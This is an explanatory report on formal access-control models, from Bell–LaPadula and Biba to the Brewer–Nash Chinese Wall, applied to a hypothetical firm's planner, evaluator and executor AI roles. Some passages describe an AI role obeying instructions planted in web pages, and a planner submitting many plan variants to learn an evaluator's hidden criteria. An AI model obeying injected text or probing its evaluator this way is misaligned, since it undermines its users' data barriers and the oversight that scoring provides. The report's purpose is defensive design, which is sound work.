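# Formal models of information barriers, from Bell–LaPadula to Brewer–Nash, and their use for separated AI roles

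## Subjects, objects, labels and the roles of an AI pipeline

A formal model of an information barrier specifies mathematically which parties in a system may read and write which information. Consultancies and banks maintain such barriers through office rules that keep staff who advise one client away from its competitor's files. Computer scientists began to formalize rules of this kind in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted to hold secret and unclassified data on the same shared machines. Bell and LaPadula sorted data and people by fixed levels of secrecy. In Brewer and Nash's later model, what a consultant may read next depends on what he has already read. Under another group of definitions, called noninterference, a system is judged by whether one party's actions affect what another party observes.

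Information-barrier models may have a new use in AI systems that developers now build from several language-model programs. These programs pass work to one another, but some should not have access to the information that others use. For example, an evaluator's scoring criteria lose much of their value once the program it evaluates can read them.

### An advisory firm with three AI roles

The running example is an advisory firm with two competing clients, A and B. The firm runs an AI pipeline with three roles, each a function with its own inputs and outputs. The planner drafts a plan from a user's instruction, the evaluator scores the plan, and the executor carries it out by calling tools to open files, search the web and send messages. Four kinds of data pass through the pipeline: the user's instruction, the files of clients A and B, web pages of unknown origin, and the evaluator's scoring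 criteria.

Anthropic has described a similar system in which planner, generator and evaluator agents built complete software applications in coding sessions of several hours. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026), the aim was coherence and better output over long runs. Secrecy between the agents was not the stated purpose, and dividing work into roles does not by itself create an information barrier.

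A language model's context is the text it receives when it produces an output: the instruction, the files opened so far and its own earlier replies. A session is one run of the model with one accumulating context, which is lost when the session ends unless a program has saved it. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* calls the agent "amnesiac" because each new run starts fresh and reads its state from files on disk. The model's weights are the trained numbers that turn a context into an output, and all sessions of the model share them. The firm's planner, evaluator and executor may therefore be the same model in three sessions, separated only by what enters each context.

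### Subjects, objects and the access matrix

A subject is an active party, such as a user, a program or, in this report, an AI role, whose reads and writes the system controls. An object is a container of information, such as a file, a message or a tool result. A program can be both at once, since one program may act on another. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel's report to the US Air Force, already used both terms.

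Computers made it necessary to distinguish people from the programs that act for them. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, observed that a safe or a pencil is passive and cannot disclose a document, whereas a program that displays a document may also copy it for the program's author without the reader's knowledge. For the same reason, Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, insists on separating the human user from the subjects that run on the user's behalf. A person with top-secret clearance may start one program at the secret level and another at the unclassified level, and the two programs have different rights. In the firm, an employee who types one instruction starts three subjects.

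The access matrix is the simplest record of who may do what. Lampson (1971) set out an early form of it in *Protection*. It has a row for each subject (Lampson's word was "domain") and a column for each object, and each cell lists the operations that the subject may perform on the object. In Lampson's figure, domain 1 owns a file, may read and write it, and has given domains 2 and 3 the right to read it. Further rules govern who may change the cells. An owner can add rights in the column of its own object, and a subject that holds a right with a "copy flag" can pass that right on.

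A system needs a component to consult the matrix, which Anderson's panel called the reference monitor. It checks every access by a subject to an object against the list of authorised accesses. The panel set three requirements for any implementation: it must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it on every access, and it must be small enough that analysts can be sure their analysis and tests are complete.

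The last of these is the hardest to meet. The panel's example was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer of the time, which ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions with its supporting software, too many to test completely. Most of it also ran with the hardware's memory checks suspended, so it failed the second requirement too. A language model is an even worse candidate for a reference monitor. If the firm wants one for its pipeline, it will have to use ordinary code that stands between the roles and their data. An instruction to the planner to ignore client B's files does not count.

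### Discretionary and mandatory control

Under discretionary control, the owner of an object decides who may use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *discretionary access control (DAC)* defines this kind of control as letting a subject that has received access pass the information on or grant its own privileges to others. File permissions on an ordinary computer work this way.

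Sandhu uses an example with three users to show why this cannot maintain a barrier. Tom has a confidential file and gives Dick, but not Harry, the right to read it. Dick copies the contents into a new file. Because he owns the copy, he can let Harry read it, and the access matrix permits every step. The same leak can happen even if Dick is loyal. Harry could write a text editor that secretly makes the copy and grants Harry access while Dick uses it. A program like this, which performs a hidden function alongside a useful one, is called a Trojan horse. An AI role that follows instructions planted in a web page is in much the same position as Dick with his editor, because whoever wrote the page now directs a subject that holds rights the writer lacks.

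Under mandatory control, a central authority sets the policy instead of leaving the decision to owners, and the system applies it to all subjects and objects. According to NIST's *mandatory access control (MAC)*, a subject with access may not pass the information to unauthorised parties, grant its privileges to others or change the security attributes on which the policy depends. Organisations may exempt particular subjects they trust.

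Mandatory control rests on a deliberately pessimistic assumption. Sandhu argues that because nobody knows what a given program does internally, we must assume that information flows from every object a process reads to every object it writes. This is far too strict for many programs, but it is nearly accurate for a language model, because any sentence in the context can affect any sentence of the output, and there is usually no way to tell from outside whether it did.

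Such control can serve two separate aims, confidentiality, which concerns the disclosure of information, and integrity, which concerns its improper modification. In Sandhu's payroll example, confidentiality means that an employee cannot find out the boss's salary, and integrity means that the employee cannot change his or her own. The firm needs both, because client A's files must not reach people who work for client B, and text from an unknown web page must not change the plan that the executor is about to carry out.

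### Denning's lattice of labels

Mandatory rules are usually based on labels rather than on the names of individual subjects and objects. A military label has a level from a ranked list (unclassified, confidential, secret, top secret) and a set of categories, which mark subject areas such as nuclear weapons. Landwehr calls these categories compartments. To get access, a person must be cleared for the level and every one of the categories.

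One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. In symbols, for levels *a* and *b* and category sets *C* and *D*:

(*a*, *C*) dominates (*b*, *D*) if and only if *a* ≥ *b* and *C* ⊇ *D*.

The join of two labels is the least label that dominates both. It has the higher of the two levels and the union of the two category sets. The greatest lower bound has the lower level and only the categories that the labels share. A partial order in which any two labels have a join and a greatest lower bound is a lattice.

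Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gives the reasons for wanting a lattice. The model has five components: a set of objects, a set of processes, a set of security classes (the labels), an operator ⊕ that gives the class of any result computed from two classes, and a relation →, where *A* → *B* means that information of class *A* may flow into class *B*, or equivalently that *B* dominates *A*. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can produce a flow that the relation forbids.

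Denning then made four assumptions and argued that each either costs nothing or follows from what "flow" means.

1. The set of classes is finite.
2. The relation → is a partial order. Every class may flow into itself, permissions chain together, and two classes that may flow into each other are really one class.
3. There is a lowest class, from which information may flow anywhere. Constants can go there.
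4. The operator ⊕ yields the least upper bound of its two classes, which is the join.

Flows should chain because a program that may copy *a* into *b* and then *b* into *c* can already move the contents of *a* into *c*. A rule against copying *a* directly into *c* would forbid the direct copy while still allowing the same flow through *b*. A similar argument supports the join. If classes *A* and *B* may each flow into class *C*, a program can copy one object of each into two containers of class *C* and multiply them there. The combination has then reached *C* by permitted steps, so the rule for combinations should allow that flow. These four assumptions imply a greatest lower bound and a highest class, and the structure is a lattice.

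The lattice makes security easy to check. If each operation respects the relation, so does any sequence of operations, so a monitor only needs to check the current one. Before data from ten sources flow into one file, it can compute the join of the ten labels and make a single comparison. The access matrix offers no comparable way to check security. Landwehr reports that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied a matrix with six rules for changing its cells and found it undecidable whether a certain right could ever appear in a certain cell, given a starting matrix. Denning was looking for restrictions that would make security simple to decide, and found them in the lattice.

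The assumptions are reasonable, but they leave things out. Denning set aside covert channels, which are signals sent through something not built to carry them, such as the load a program puts on the machine. Sandhu points to legitimate policies that reject chaining, such as one that releases secret data only through a process that cleans them first. The join can also be too low. Landwehr imagines a picture of the Statue of Liberty and a caption that reads "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". Each could be unclassified and the two together might be top secret, but the join of two unclassified labels is unclassified. Landwehr calls this the aggregation problem. For paper documents, the author and a security officer were responsible for solving it, and no formula for ⊕ that uses only labels will replace them.

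### The firm's sixteen labels

The firm needs less than an army does. Let it have two levels, internal and restricted, with restricted the higher, and three categories: A, B and criteria. Three categories give eight possible sets, counting the empty set ∅, and two levels times eight sets make 16 labels. The lowest is (internal, ∅) and the highest is (restricted, {A, B, criteria}). Some of the firm's objects might carry these labels:

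| Object | Label |
|---|---|
| User's instruction with no client secrets in it | (internal, ∅) |
| Web page of unknown origin | (internal, ∅) |
| Routine correspondence with client A | (internal, {A}) |
| Client A's merger plans | (restricted, {A}) |
| Routine correspondence with client B | (internal, {B}) |
| Evaluator's scoring criteria | (restricted, {criteria}) |

The label on A's merger plans dominates the label on A's correspondence because it has the same category and a higher level. The label on A's merger plans, (restricted, {A}), also has a higher level than the label on B's correspondence, (internal, {B}), but does not dominate it because it lacks category B. The label on B's correspondence lacks category A, so it does not dominate the other label either. Of the 120 pairs of different labels in this lattice, 55 are incomparable, meaning that neither label dominates the other. Categories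 exist so that access to client A's most sensitive papers does not give a role access to even the most trivial letter from client B.

Suppose the evaluator reviews a plan using A's correspondence, labelled (internal, {A}), and the scoring criteria, labelled (restricted, {criteria}). Because the review may contain information from both, its label is the join of their labels, (restricted, {A, criteria}). A planner with the label (restricted, {A}) cannot read the review, even if it consists of the single word "good", because the label depends on the inputs and not on how much information the review contains.

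Denning allowed an object's label either to stay fixed or to change with the object's contents. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system of the late 1960s that Landwehr describes, used changing labels before Denning's theory existed. It gave each new file the highest level and all the categories found among the files the job had opened since log-in. A session with a language model accumulates text similarly, so the natural label for its context would be the join of the labels of everything that has entered it.

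Four of the 16 labels contain both A and B. The firm wants no role ever to hold one of these labels, but Denning's fourth assumption requires them to exist because any two labels must have a join. In practice, labels can go unused. Sandhu cites a lattice drawn from military practice, with four levels and eight categories, that used 21 of 1,024 possible labels. But the lattice does not mark mixing A and B as worse than mixing A and criteria, so the firm has to add that judgement separately.

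The table also gives the user's instruction and the unknown web page the same label. This is correct for confidentiality, because neither contains a secret, but it is a serious mistake for integrity, because the executor should obey the instruction and distrust the page. Adding a second label for integrity fixes this. Sandhu shows that the confidentiality and integrity lattices combine into a single lattice, so the mathematics stays the same, though the number of labels multiplies.

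So far the firm has labels on its data but no rules for its roles. Can rules based on these labels specify what the planner, the evaluator and the executor may each read, while still letting them do their work? And do language models meet the assumptions behind such rules, that information comes in separate, labelled objects and that a subject learns only what it reads through the monitor?

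## The case for fixed levels: Bell and LaPadula's model

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor to the US Air Force, wrote the most influential set of rules based on such labels. In *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), they considered a computer on which many users work at once on a common database, where users have different clearances and the data have different classifications. Landwehr calls this way of running a computer multilevel, because some users may lack clearance for some of the information on it.

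Bell's assignment was to produce a mathematical model of computer security, with no other details given, according to a summary of one of his talks by CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University. He and LaPadula therefore had to decide what "secure" meant. They used the military sense, in which a compromise occurs when a process gets access to information without the right clearance or a need to know it. They modelled only what happens inside the computer, and they wanted absolute answers rather than probabilities, so a system that leaks even rarely counts as insecure.

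### The state of the machine

The model treats the computer as a machine that moves from one state to the next as subjects make requests. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restated it in modern notation. Leaving out a hierarchy of objects that matters little here, a state has three parts, (*b*, *M*, *f*):

- *b* is the set of current accesses. Each is a triple (*s*, *o*, *x*), meaning that subject *s* now has access to object *o* in mode *x*.
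- *M* is the access matrix, whose cells list the permitted modes.
- *f* consists of three functions that give the clearance of each subject, the classification of each object and the current level of each subject.

A subject's clearance is the highest label at which it may work, and its current level is the label at which it is working now. The clearance must dominate the current level.

The four modes are combinations of observing an object and altering it. Read access lets a subject only observe, append access only alter, and write access do both. Execute access allows neither, which is odd because running a program reveals something about its contents. Bell and LaPadula admitted that execute access does not usually work this way on real hardware.

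Rushby also identified an assumption that Bell and LaPadula had left unstated. The states in their model record who has access to what, but not what programs do with the contents. For the record to be meaningful, a program's output must depend only on objects its subject may observe, and the program must change only objects its subject may alter. In the firm's pipeline, ordinary code would have to ensure this by building each role's context only from the objects that role currently has open.

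### The three properties of a secure state

A state is secure if it has three properties:

1. **Simple security property.** If *s* has read or write access to *o*, the clearance of *s* dominates the classification of *o*.
2. **\*-property.** If *s* has read access to *o*, the current level of *s* dominates the classification of *o*. If *s* has append access, the classification of *o* dominates the current level of *s*. If *s* has write access, the two are equal.
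3. **Discretionary security property.** Every current access appears in the matrix *M*.

In *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, Bell (1988) described the simple security property as the direct analogue of military regulations on access to classified documents. The \*-property came from the worry that a cleared user might run a Trojan horse that copies a secret file into a container with a lower label. People without clearance could then read the copy without breaking the simple security property. In a passage that Rushby quotes, Bell and LaPadula wrote that they expected "protection of information containers rather than of the information itself".

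The \*-property therefore applies to the program even if its user is trustworthy. Bell and LaPadula's first version required that the classification of any object a subject could alter dominate the classification of any object it could observe at the same time. They later noticed that if a subject has write access to two objects, both must have the same label, and that this label lies between the labels of the objects the subject reads and those of the objects it appends to. They named it the current level. This simplified the checks because the monitor could compare each object with one label instead of comparing all the objects with one another.

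Some programs cannot work under the \*-property. According to Bell, trusted subjects were added to the model after difficulties with MITRE's prototype of a secure Unix system showed that the original rule was too simple. A trusted subject is exempt from the \*-property but not from the other two properties. The people who run the system have to examine a trusted subject's code, because they rely on it to put information only into containers with suitable labels.

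Even an honest trusted subject can leak information. Rushby gives Taylor's example of a trusted program that copies one file into another with the same label. During the copying, a second subject raises the source file's label and adds more sensitive material. The trusted program then copies that material into the file with the lower label, because its designers never considered that a label might change mid-copy.

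### The three roles under the rules

Suppose the firm runs its pipeline on a job that needs client A's merger plans, labelled (restricted, {A}). It could set the current levels like this:

| Role | Current level | May read | May write or append to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | (restricted, {A}) | Instruction, web page, all of A's files | The 4 restricted labels that include A |
| Evaluator | (restricted, {A, criteria}) | The same, plus the plan and the scoring criteria | The 2 restricted labels that include both A and criteria |
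| Executor | (restricted, {A}) | The same as the planner, plus the plan | The 4 restricted labels that include A |

The planner may read the merger plans, and no role may read client B's correspondence. Once the planner has opened the merger plans, it can save its plan at its own level or append it to the evaluator's inbox at (restricted, {A, criteria}). It cannot add a summary to the file of routine correspondence with A, because that file is labelled only (internal, {A}). The matrix can narrow these rights further. If the executor needs only the finished plan, the firm can leave the executor's cell for the merger plans empty, even though the executor's level would allow it to read them.

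The evaluator can read the plan but cannot ask for a revision, because its reviews are above the planner's level. The rule that protects the scoring criteria therefore also blocks the feedback the firm wanted the evaluator to provide. A trusted subject could restore this feedback, for example a short program that reads each review and sends the planner only "pass" or "fail". However, a planner that submits many slightly different plans can gradually learn the criteria from these results, and the firm would have to accept that risk.

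The executor cannot search the web while it holds A's merger plans, because sending a query to an outside site amounts to writing at the lowest label. This restriction is sensible, since the query might name the company A wants to buy. The firm can instead run the searches first in a separate session at (internal, ∅) and let the executor read the results, since the model allows reading downward. To send the final message to client A, the firm needs an outgoing channel labeled (restricted, {A}).

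The firm could still give a role the clearance (restricted, {A, B}), and that role could then read both clients' files without breaking any rule.

### The Basic Security Theorem

A system is secure if every state it can reach is secure. Nobody can inspect all of those states one by one, so Bell and LaPadula looked for a condition on single steps. Their Basic Security Theorem, in corrected form, is that a system is secure if and only if its initial state is secure and every transition meets two conditions:

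1. It adds no access that would violate one of the properties in the new state.
2. It removes any existing access that would violate one of them in the new state.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The initial state is secure by assumption. If the state after *n* − 1 steps is secure, a violation in the next state could come only from an improper new access or from an old access that a change of labels or permissions has made improper. The two conditions rule out these cases respectively, so the next state is secure too.

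Bell and LaPadula applied results of this kind to 11 rules modelled on Multics, the operating system for which they intended the model. One of these rules, *get-read*, handles a request to read an object. It checks the request against the matrix and tests whether the subject's clearance dominates the object's classification. For an untrusted subject, it also tests whether the subject's current level dominates that classification. If the request passes every test, the rule adds one triple to *b*. A secure state stays secure because the rule changes no labels and adds only the access it has tested.

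Bell and LaPadula wanted only to show that security is inductive, so that checking the proposed new state is enough. They contrasted this with the harder problem of preventing deadlock, in which programs wait for one another forever. Rushby observes that they made no later use of the theorem and that its conditions are not helpful enough to be a basis for proving a real system secure.

### McLean's reversed property and System Z

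Others went further than the theorem's inventors and argued that it gave developers a reason to trust systems built on the model. McLean (1985) responded to this argument in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*. He replaced the \*-property with a †-property, which essentially reverses it: a subject may write to an object if the subject's current level dominates the object's classification. A program with secret information can then copy it into an unclassified file, such as the *Washington Post* in McLean's example.

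McLean then proved the Basic Security Theorem for this model. The proof is the same as before, with one property substituted for the other, because the induction never uses the content of the property. If the machine starts with no violations and no step introduces or keeps one, it will never have any, whatever counts as a violation. McLean concluded that the theorem is "a property of state indexing, not of security". He added that a matching theorem holds for deadlock, so even the contrast Bell and LaPadula had drawn was mistaken.

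This is hard to answer. The theorem shows that a definition of security can be checked step by step, but it gives no evidence that the definition is good. McLean thought two harder tasks remained: finding a definition that captures what people mean by security, and proving that a real system meets it.

McLean's second criticism was of the definition itself. *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) describes System Z, which starts in a secure state and has only one kind of action. When a subject requests any access to an object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in the matrix and grants the access.

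In the firm, a role working for client B could request client A's merger plans, and System Z would relabel everything as (internal, ∅) and open the file. The role's clearance would then dominate the file's classification, the role's current level would equal that classification, and the matrix would contain the permission. The new state has all three properties, so System Z is secure by Bell and LaPadula's definition, even though any subject can read anything by requesting it.

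McLean concluded that no definition based only on secure states can be adequate, because System Z's flaw lies in how it moves from one state to the next. He also proposed a definition of a secure action, under which a single step could not both change labels and grant access. But he conceded that his version still allowed someone to lower an object's label while nobody had the object open, which could lead to a breach. He doubted that a single definition of security exists and suggested working out a separate one for each application.

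The dispute had practical consequences because, according to McLean's *The specification and modeling of computer security* (1990), the Bell–LaPadula model was central to how the US National Computer Security Center evaluated trusted systems. The Department of Defense's evaluation criteria stated that the \*-property was sufficient to stop Trojan horses from compromising information. McLean argued in 1987 that System Z disproves this.

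### Bell's reply and the tranquillity condition

Bell answered that McLean had misunderstood what a model is for. In his view, a security model resembles Newton's model of the solar system, which leaves out most of reality to make one problem tractable. He and LaPadula had defined "secure" by three aspects of security and said openly that there were others. A designer who finds System Z's rule unacceptable can add a condition that excludes it. Bell thought McLean had shown only that two definitions differ, and he did not consider this a refutation, since the greatest common divisor also has several inequivalent definitions.

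Bell also argued that lowering every label can be right. Military observers who carry a computer into the field may need to destroy its secrets before the enemy captures it. Their system overwrites every file and then relabels the empty files as unclassified. Bell imagined a modeller who finds this rule in a design and asks the designer, "Is that what you meant?", and the designer of the observers' computer would say yes.

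The example helps Bell less than he supposed. The overwriting does not appear in the model, as he noted, because the model records accesses and labels but not contents. Relabelling empty files and relabelling full ones are therefore the same transition in the model. A person has to tell them apart, which supports McLean's view that satisfying the definition does not make a system secure. Bell's defence justifies using the model as a design tool, but not as a certificate of security, which is how the evaluators had been using it.

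The condition that excludes System Z is called tranquillity, and Bell distinguished two forms of it. Under strong tranquillity, the labels of objects never change after the initial state. Under weak tranquillity, they change only when an authorized subject explicitly requests it. Bell pointed out that the strong form was in the first report of 1973. McLean had already objected that it was absent from the unified report of 1976, and that one of that report's Multics rules violates it by changing an object's classification. McLean also thought that a system that never allowed such changes would be too confining to use.

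Rushby's analysis of that rule shows how much the three properties leave out. The rule includes a check that stops an untrusted subject from lowering an object's label. The formal definition doesn't require this check, since the rule would preserve all three properties without it, but Rushby calls it "utterly essential" to any real security.

With fixed labels, however, a more useful result than the Basic Security Theorem is available. Suppose that information passes from object *o*₁ to *o*₂ through an untrusted subject *s*₁, then to *o*₃ through *s*₂, and that neither the objects' classifications nor the subjects' current levels change. Writing ≤ for "is dominated by", the \*-property gives

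*o*₁ ≤ *s*₁ ≤ *o*₂ ≤ *s*₂ ≤ *o*₃,

where each letter stands for the label of that subject or object. However long the chain, the label at its end dominates the label at its start. This argument does depend on the content of the \*-property, and McLean's reversed version breaks it at the first write. It is the part of the model that the firm can use, provided that its trusted subjects are few and its labels stay put.

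The labels of subjects need the same care. McLean remarked that the \*-property is too strict for a process with no memory, which cannot carry anything from an earlier read to a later write. Letting a process lower its current level freely is dangerous if it does have memory. An executor that has read A's merger plans still has them in its context after it closes the file, so its level must not fall during the session. To get an executor at a lower level, the firm has to start a new session with an empty context. A program can also encode a secret in its choice of which low-level files to hold open when its level drops. This is one of the covert channels that the noninterference definitions are meant to catch.

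### Biba's reversed order for integrity

All these rules protect only confidentiality, so they let the executor read a web page of unknown origin. Ken Biba, also writing for MITRE's Air Force project, addressed integrity in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He called a subsystem sound if one can trust it to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, and he called improper modification "sabotage".

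Biba's example was a database of transport routes that many ordinary programs consult and that military logistics depend on in an emergency. Everyone should be able to read it, but almost nobody should be able to change it. No single security level can achieve both, so Biba gave each subject and object a second label, an integrity level. An object's integrity level reflects the damage that sabotage of its information would do, whereas its security level reflects the damage from disclosure.

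His strict integrity policy is Bell and LaPadula's order reversed. With *i* for the integrity level:

- *s* may observe *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*), so a subject may not read less trusted data.
- *s* may modify *o* only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*), so a subject may not write to more trusted data.
- *s*₁ may invoke *s*₂ only if *i*(*s*₂) ≤ *i*(*s*₁), so a subject may not call on a more trusted one.

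Biba proved that the integrity level never rises along any chain of reads and writes. The proof is the same as the one above, with the inequalities reversed.

He also offered two looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a subject may read anything, but its integrity level falls to that of the least trusted object it has read. Under the ring policy, it may read anything and keep its level. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, the ring policy assumes subjects can process their inputs correctly, whereas the low-water mark policy accepts that the source may contaminate them. According to Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, a lecture at the University of Texas, only strict integrity had much continuing influence.

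Suppose the firm treats the instruction and the plan as trusted and the web page as untrusted. The ring policy would leave the executor trusted after it read the page. This assumes the executor can ignore any commands it finds there, which a language model cannot do reliably. Strict integrity would forbid a trusted executor from opening the page. Under the low-water mark policy, the executor could open the page but would then become untrusted and could no longer modify anything trusted. Biba disliked this policy because a subject could cut itself off from objects it needed and could recover only by being restarted. Restarting is less of a problem for a language-model role, which can begin again with an empty context.

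The firm has to keep confidentiality and integrity labels separate. If one label serves for both, Bell and LaPadula's rule lets a subject read only at or below its level, and Biba's lets it read only at or above. No information can then flow between different classes, as Ray (2018) notes in lecture notes from Colorado State University. With separate labels, an executor under the low-water mark policy that has read both A's merger plans and an unknown web page may write only to untrusted, restricted objects whose categories include A. It therefore cannot write to a channel for trusted messages to client A.

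## The case for rules that depend on past access: Brewer and Nash's Chinese Wall

Under Bell and LaPadula's rules, a role cleared for two clients may read both clients' files, and a role cleared for only one may never read the other's. An advisory business needs a barrier that depends on what an analyst has already read. A new analyst may advise any company, but once he has read one oil company's confidential files, he must not read another's. Brewer and Nash modeled this practice mathematically in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), and named the model after the financial trade's term for such a barrier.

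The UK Stock Exchange's rules on Chinese Walls had legal authority under the Financial Services Act 1986, and a firm that enforced them correctly had a defence against certain criminal charges. Brewer and Nash therefore treated the policy as a form of mandatory control, even though it lets the analyst choose the first company. They also claimed that Bell and LaPadula's model cannot represent the policy correctly.

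### Datasets, conflict classes and a record of access

Brewer and Nash arranged a firm's files in three tiers. The lowest tier consists of objects, each with information about a single company. All the objects about one company make up its company dataset, and the datasets of competing companies make up a conflict-of-interest class. Every object *o* is labelled with its class, *x*(*o*), and its dataset, *y*(*o*). Each dataset belongs to only one class.

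Their example has three datasets. Bank-A is alone in the class of banks, while Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B share the class of petroleum companies.

The model also needs a record of past access, because the rules depend on what a subject has already read. Brewer and Nash used a matrix *N* with a row for each subject and a column for each object. The entry *N*(*s*, *o*) is true if subject *s* has or has had access to object *o*. *N* therefore records what a subject has done, unlike Lampson's access matrix, which lists what a subject may do. Every entry starts as false, and no rule changes a true entry to false.

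This record covers only what a user has read on the computer. An analyst who spent last year working for Oil Company-B starts with an empty row, so the system will let him open Oil Company-A's files.

### The read rule and the number of analysts

Brewer and Nash called their rule on reading the simple security rule, after Bell and LaPadula's:

Subject *s* may access object *o* if and only if, for every object *p* with *N*(*s*, *p*) true, *x*(*p*) ≠ *x*(*o*) or *y*(*p*) = *y*(*o*).

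A subject may read an object only if everything it has already read either comes from a different conflict class or concerns the same company. A subject that has read nothing meets this condition, so the system always grants its first request.

Suppose an analyst begins with a file on Oil Company-A. He may keep reading about that company, and he may also open Bank-A's files, because the bank is in another class. If he asks for a file on Oil Company-B, the system refuses. Had he begun with Oil Company-B, it would have refused him Oil Company-A instead. He may read the bank's files before or after those of either oil company.

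Brewer and Nash proved four theorems, T1 to T4, about their rules. T1 is that once a subject has accessed an object, the only other objects it can access are in the same dataset or in a different class. For example, a subject cannot read files on both oil companies, because *N* would already contain its access to the first company's file when it requested the second's, and the rule would refuse the request. It follows that a subject can have access to at most one dataset in each class, which is T2.

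Under T3, a firm needs at least *n* subjects to read all *n* datasets in a class, because each subject can read only one of them. A finance house with five motor companies as clients therefore needs at least five analysts.

Five analysts may not be enough, because they choose freely which companies' files to read. Suppose each chooses a different motor company, but all five choose Oil Company-A. None of them can then read Oil Company-B's files. To avoid this, the firm must either add a sixth analyst or steer the choices from the start. Each analyst must be a different person because, as Brewer and Nash saw, a single user could otherwise get around the rule by opening each competitor's files through a different program.

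### Sanitized information

Analysts also need to compare companies, but the read rule prevents this when the companies compete. Brewer and Nash therefore set aside one dataset, *y*₀, for sanitized information, which is company information disguised so that a reader cannot tell which company it came from. This dataset is the only member of its conflict class, so by T2 every subject can read it without any exception to the read rule.

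Brewer and Nash acknowledged that sanitization, which disguises the source of information, fails unless there are enough data to stop a reader from working out the source. They then set the problem of inference aside and assumed that sanitization is possible. They said this had proved true in practice, citing another paper by Brewer.

The assumption is weakest when a class is small. Suppose the sanitized dataset gives 10 per cent as the average profit margin of the two oil companies. An analyst who has read that Oil Company-A's margin is 12 per cent can work out, without breaking any rule, that Oil Company-B's is 8 per cent. The advisory firm has two competing clients, so any average it publishes internally has the same problem.

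### The write rule

The read rule alone does not keep competitors' information apart. Suppose User-A has opened Oil Company-A's files, User-B has opened Oil Company-B's files, and both also work with Bank-A's files. Both users comply with the rule. But if User-A copies information from Oil Company-A into one of Bank-A's files, User-B can read it there and then has information about both oil companies.

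User-A need not intend this. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, pointed out that a dishonest consultant can leak information by telephone, which no computer system can prevent. But a write rule can stop a Trojan horse in the consultant's software.

Brewer and Nash's write rule, which they called the \*-property, allows subject *s* to write to object *o* only if it meets two conditions:

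1. The read rule permits *s* to access *o*.
2. There is no object *p* that *s* can read for which *y*(*p*) ≠ *y*(*o*) and *y*(*p*) ≠ *y*₀.

Under the second condition, a subject can write to a dataset only if all the unsanitized information it can read comes from that dataset. User-A can read Oil Company-A's unsanitized files, which are outside Bank-A's dataset, so he cannot write to Bank-A's files. This stops the leak before User-B is involved.

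T4 is the general result that unsanitized information stays within its own company dataset, while sanitized information may flow anywhere. A subject can carry information from *p* to *o* only if it can read *p* and write to *o*, and the write rule allows this only if the two objects share a dataset or *p* is sanitized. A chain of such steps that starts in Oil Company-A's dataset therefore never leaves it.

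The same restriction applies to writing to the sanitized dataset, *y*₀. An analyst who has read Oil Company-A's files cannot write to it, so nobody who obeys the rule can produce the sanitized version of those files. Someone has to be exempt, like the trusted subjects that Bell and LaPadula added to their model, but Brewer and Nash's rules include no such exemption.

### What the write rule costs

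The rule prevents leaks by blocking most writing. Sandhu pointed out that after reading unsanitized data from one dataset, a subject can write only to that dataset, and after reading such data from two, it cannot write at all. An analyst who advises an oil company and a bank could read both sets of files but could not save a note in either, although the two companies do not compete. Sandhu considered this unacceptable in any system meant to be more than a read-only store of confidential information.

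Taken literally, the rule is even stricter. Sharifi (2013), in *On the Design and Testing of Authorization Systems*, showed that a subject could write to an unsanitized object only if all the unsanitized objects in the system belonged to a single conflict class. This is because Brewer and Nash's informal statement of the rule covers any object that "can be read". An analyst who has opened only Oil Company-A's files can still read Bank-A's, so the rule prevents him from writing to Oil Company-A's files. The formal version in Brewer and Nash's annex avoids the problem by counting only objects that the subject has accessed.

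Suppose the advisory firm applies the Chinese Wall model to its pipeline. It puts clients A and B in one conflict class, gives the scoring criteria a dataset and a conflict class of their own, and treats the user's instruction and the web page as sanitized. A planner that has read A's merger plans can no longer read B's files, regardless of its clearance. The planner can also save its plan in A's dataset, where the executor can read it.

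Once the evaluator has read the plan and the scoring criteria, it has read unsanitized data from two datasets, so Brewer and Nash's rules don't let it write anything. Under Bell and LaPadula's rules, it could file its review under the join of the two labels. In Brewer and Nash's model, every object belongs to exactly one dataset, so there is nowhere to put a review that draws on two. If the firm moved the criteria into the sanitized dataset, the evaluator could write its review in A's dataset, but the planner could then read the criteria.

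### What the rules left unsettled

Chinese Wall policies were later used in practice, including in Unix systems and in Xen, which lets several organisations share one machine, but the original rules had never had a full machine-checked proof. In *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, Capozucca, Horne and colleagues (2024) set out to supply one and found that they first had to decide how to interpret the rules.

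Their main difficulty was whether permission to write to an object includes permission to read it. *N* has only one entry for each subject and object, and Brewer and Nash said only that it records "access". On a strict interpretation, the system records every write in *N* as if the subject had also read the object. On a looser one, writing leaves *N* unchanged, so a subject that has read nothing may write to every dataset.

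Earlier writers had disagreed about this, and Capozucca and colleagues also disagreed among themselves. They argued that the looser interpretation still protects confidentiality, because a subject that has read nothing can write only what it knew before it entered the system. Both interpretations can operate in one system without weakening it.

They also drew attention to something that Brewer and Nash had left implicit, which is that a subject can lose permission to write. To make this visible, they added a second matrix, *W*, which records where each subject may currently write. When a subject reads an unsanitized object, the system deletes its write permissions for all other datasets. On the looser interpretation, one analyst's requests would have these effects:

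| Request | Has read (*N*) | May write to (*W*) |
|---|---|---|
| Write to Bank-A | Nothing | Bank-A |
| Write to Oil Company-A | Nothing | Bank-A and Oil Company-A |
| Read Oil Company-A | Oil Company-A | Oil Company-A |
| Read Bank-A | Oil Company-A and Bank-A | Nothing |

On the strict interpretation, the first request would also record Bank-A as read, and the system would refuse the second. On either interpretation, reading sanitized information never removes a write permission.

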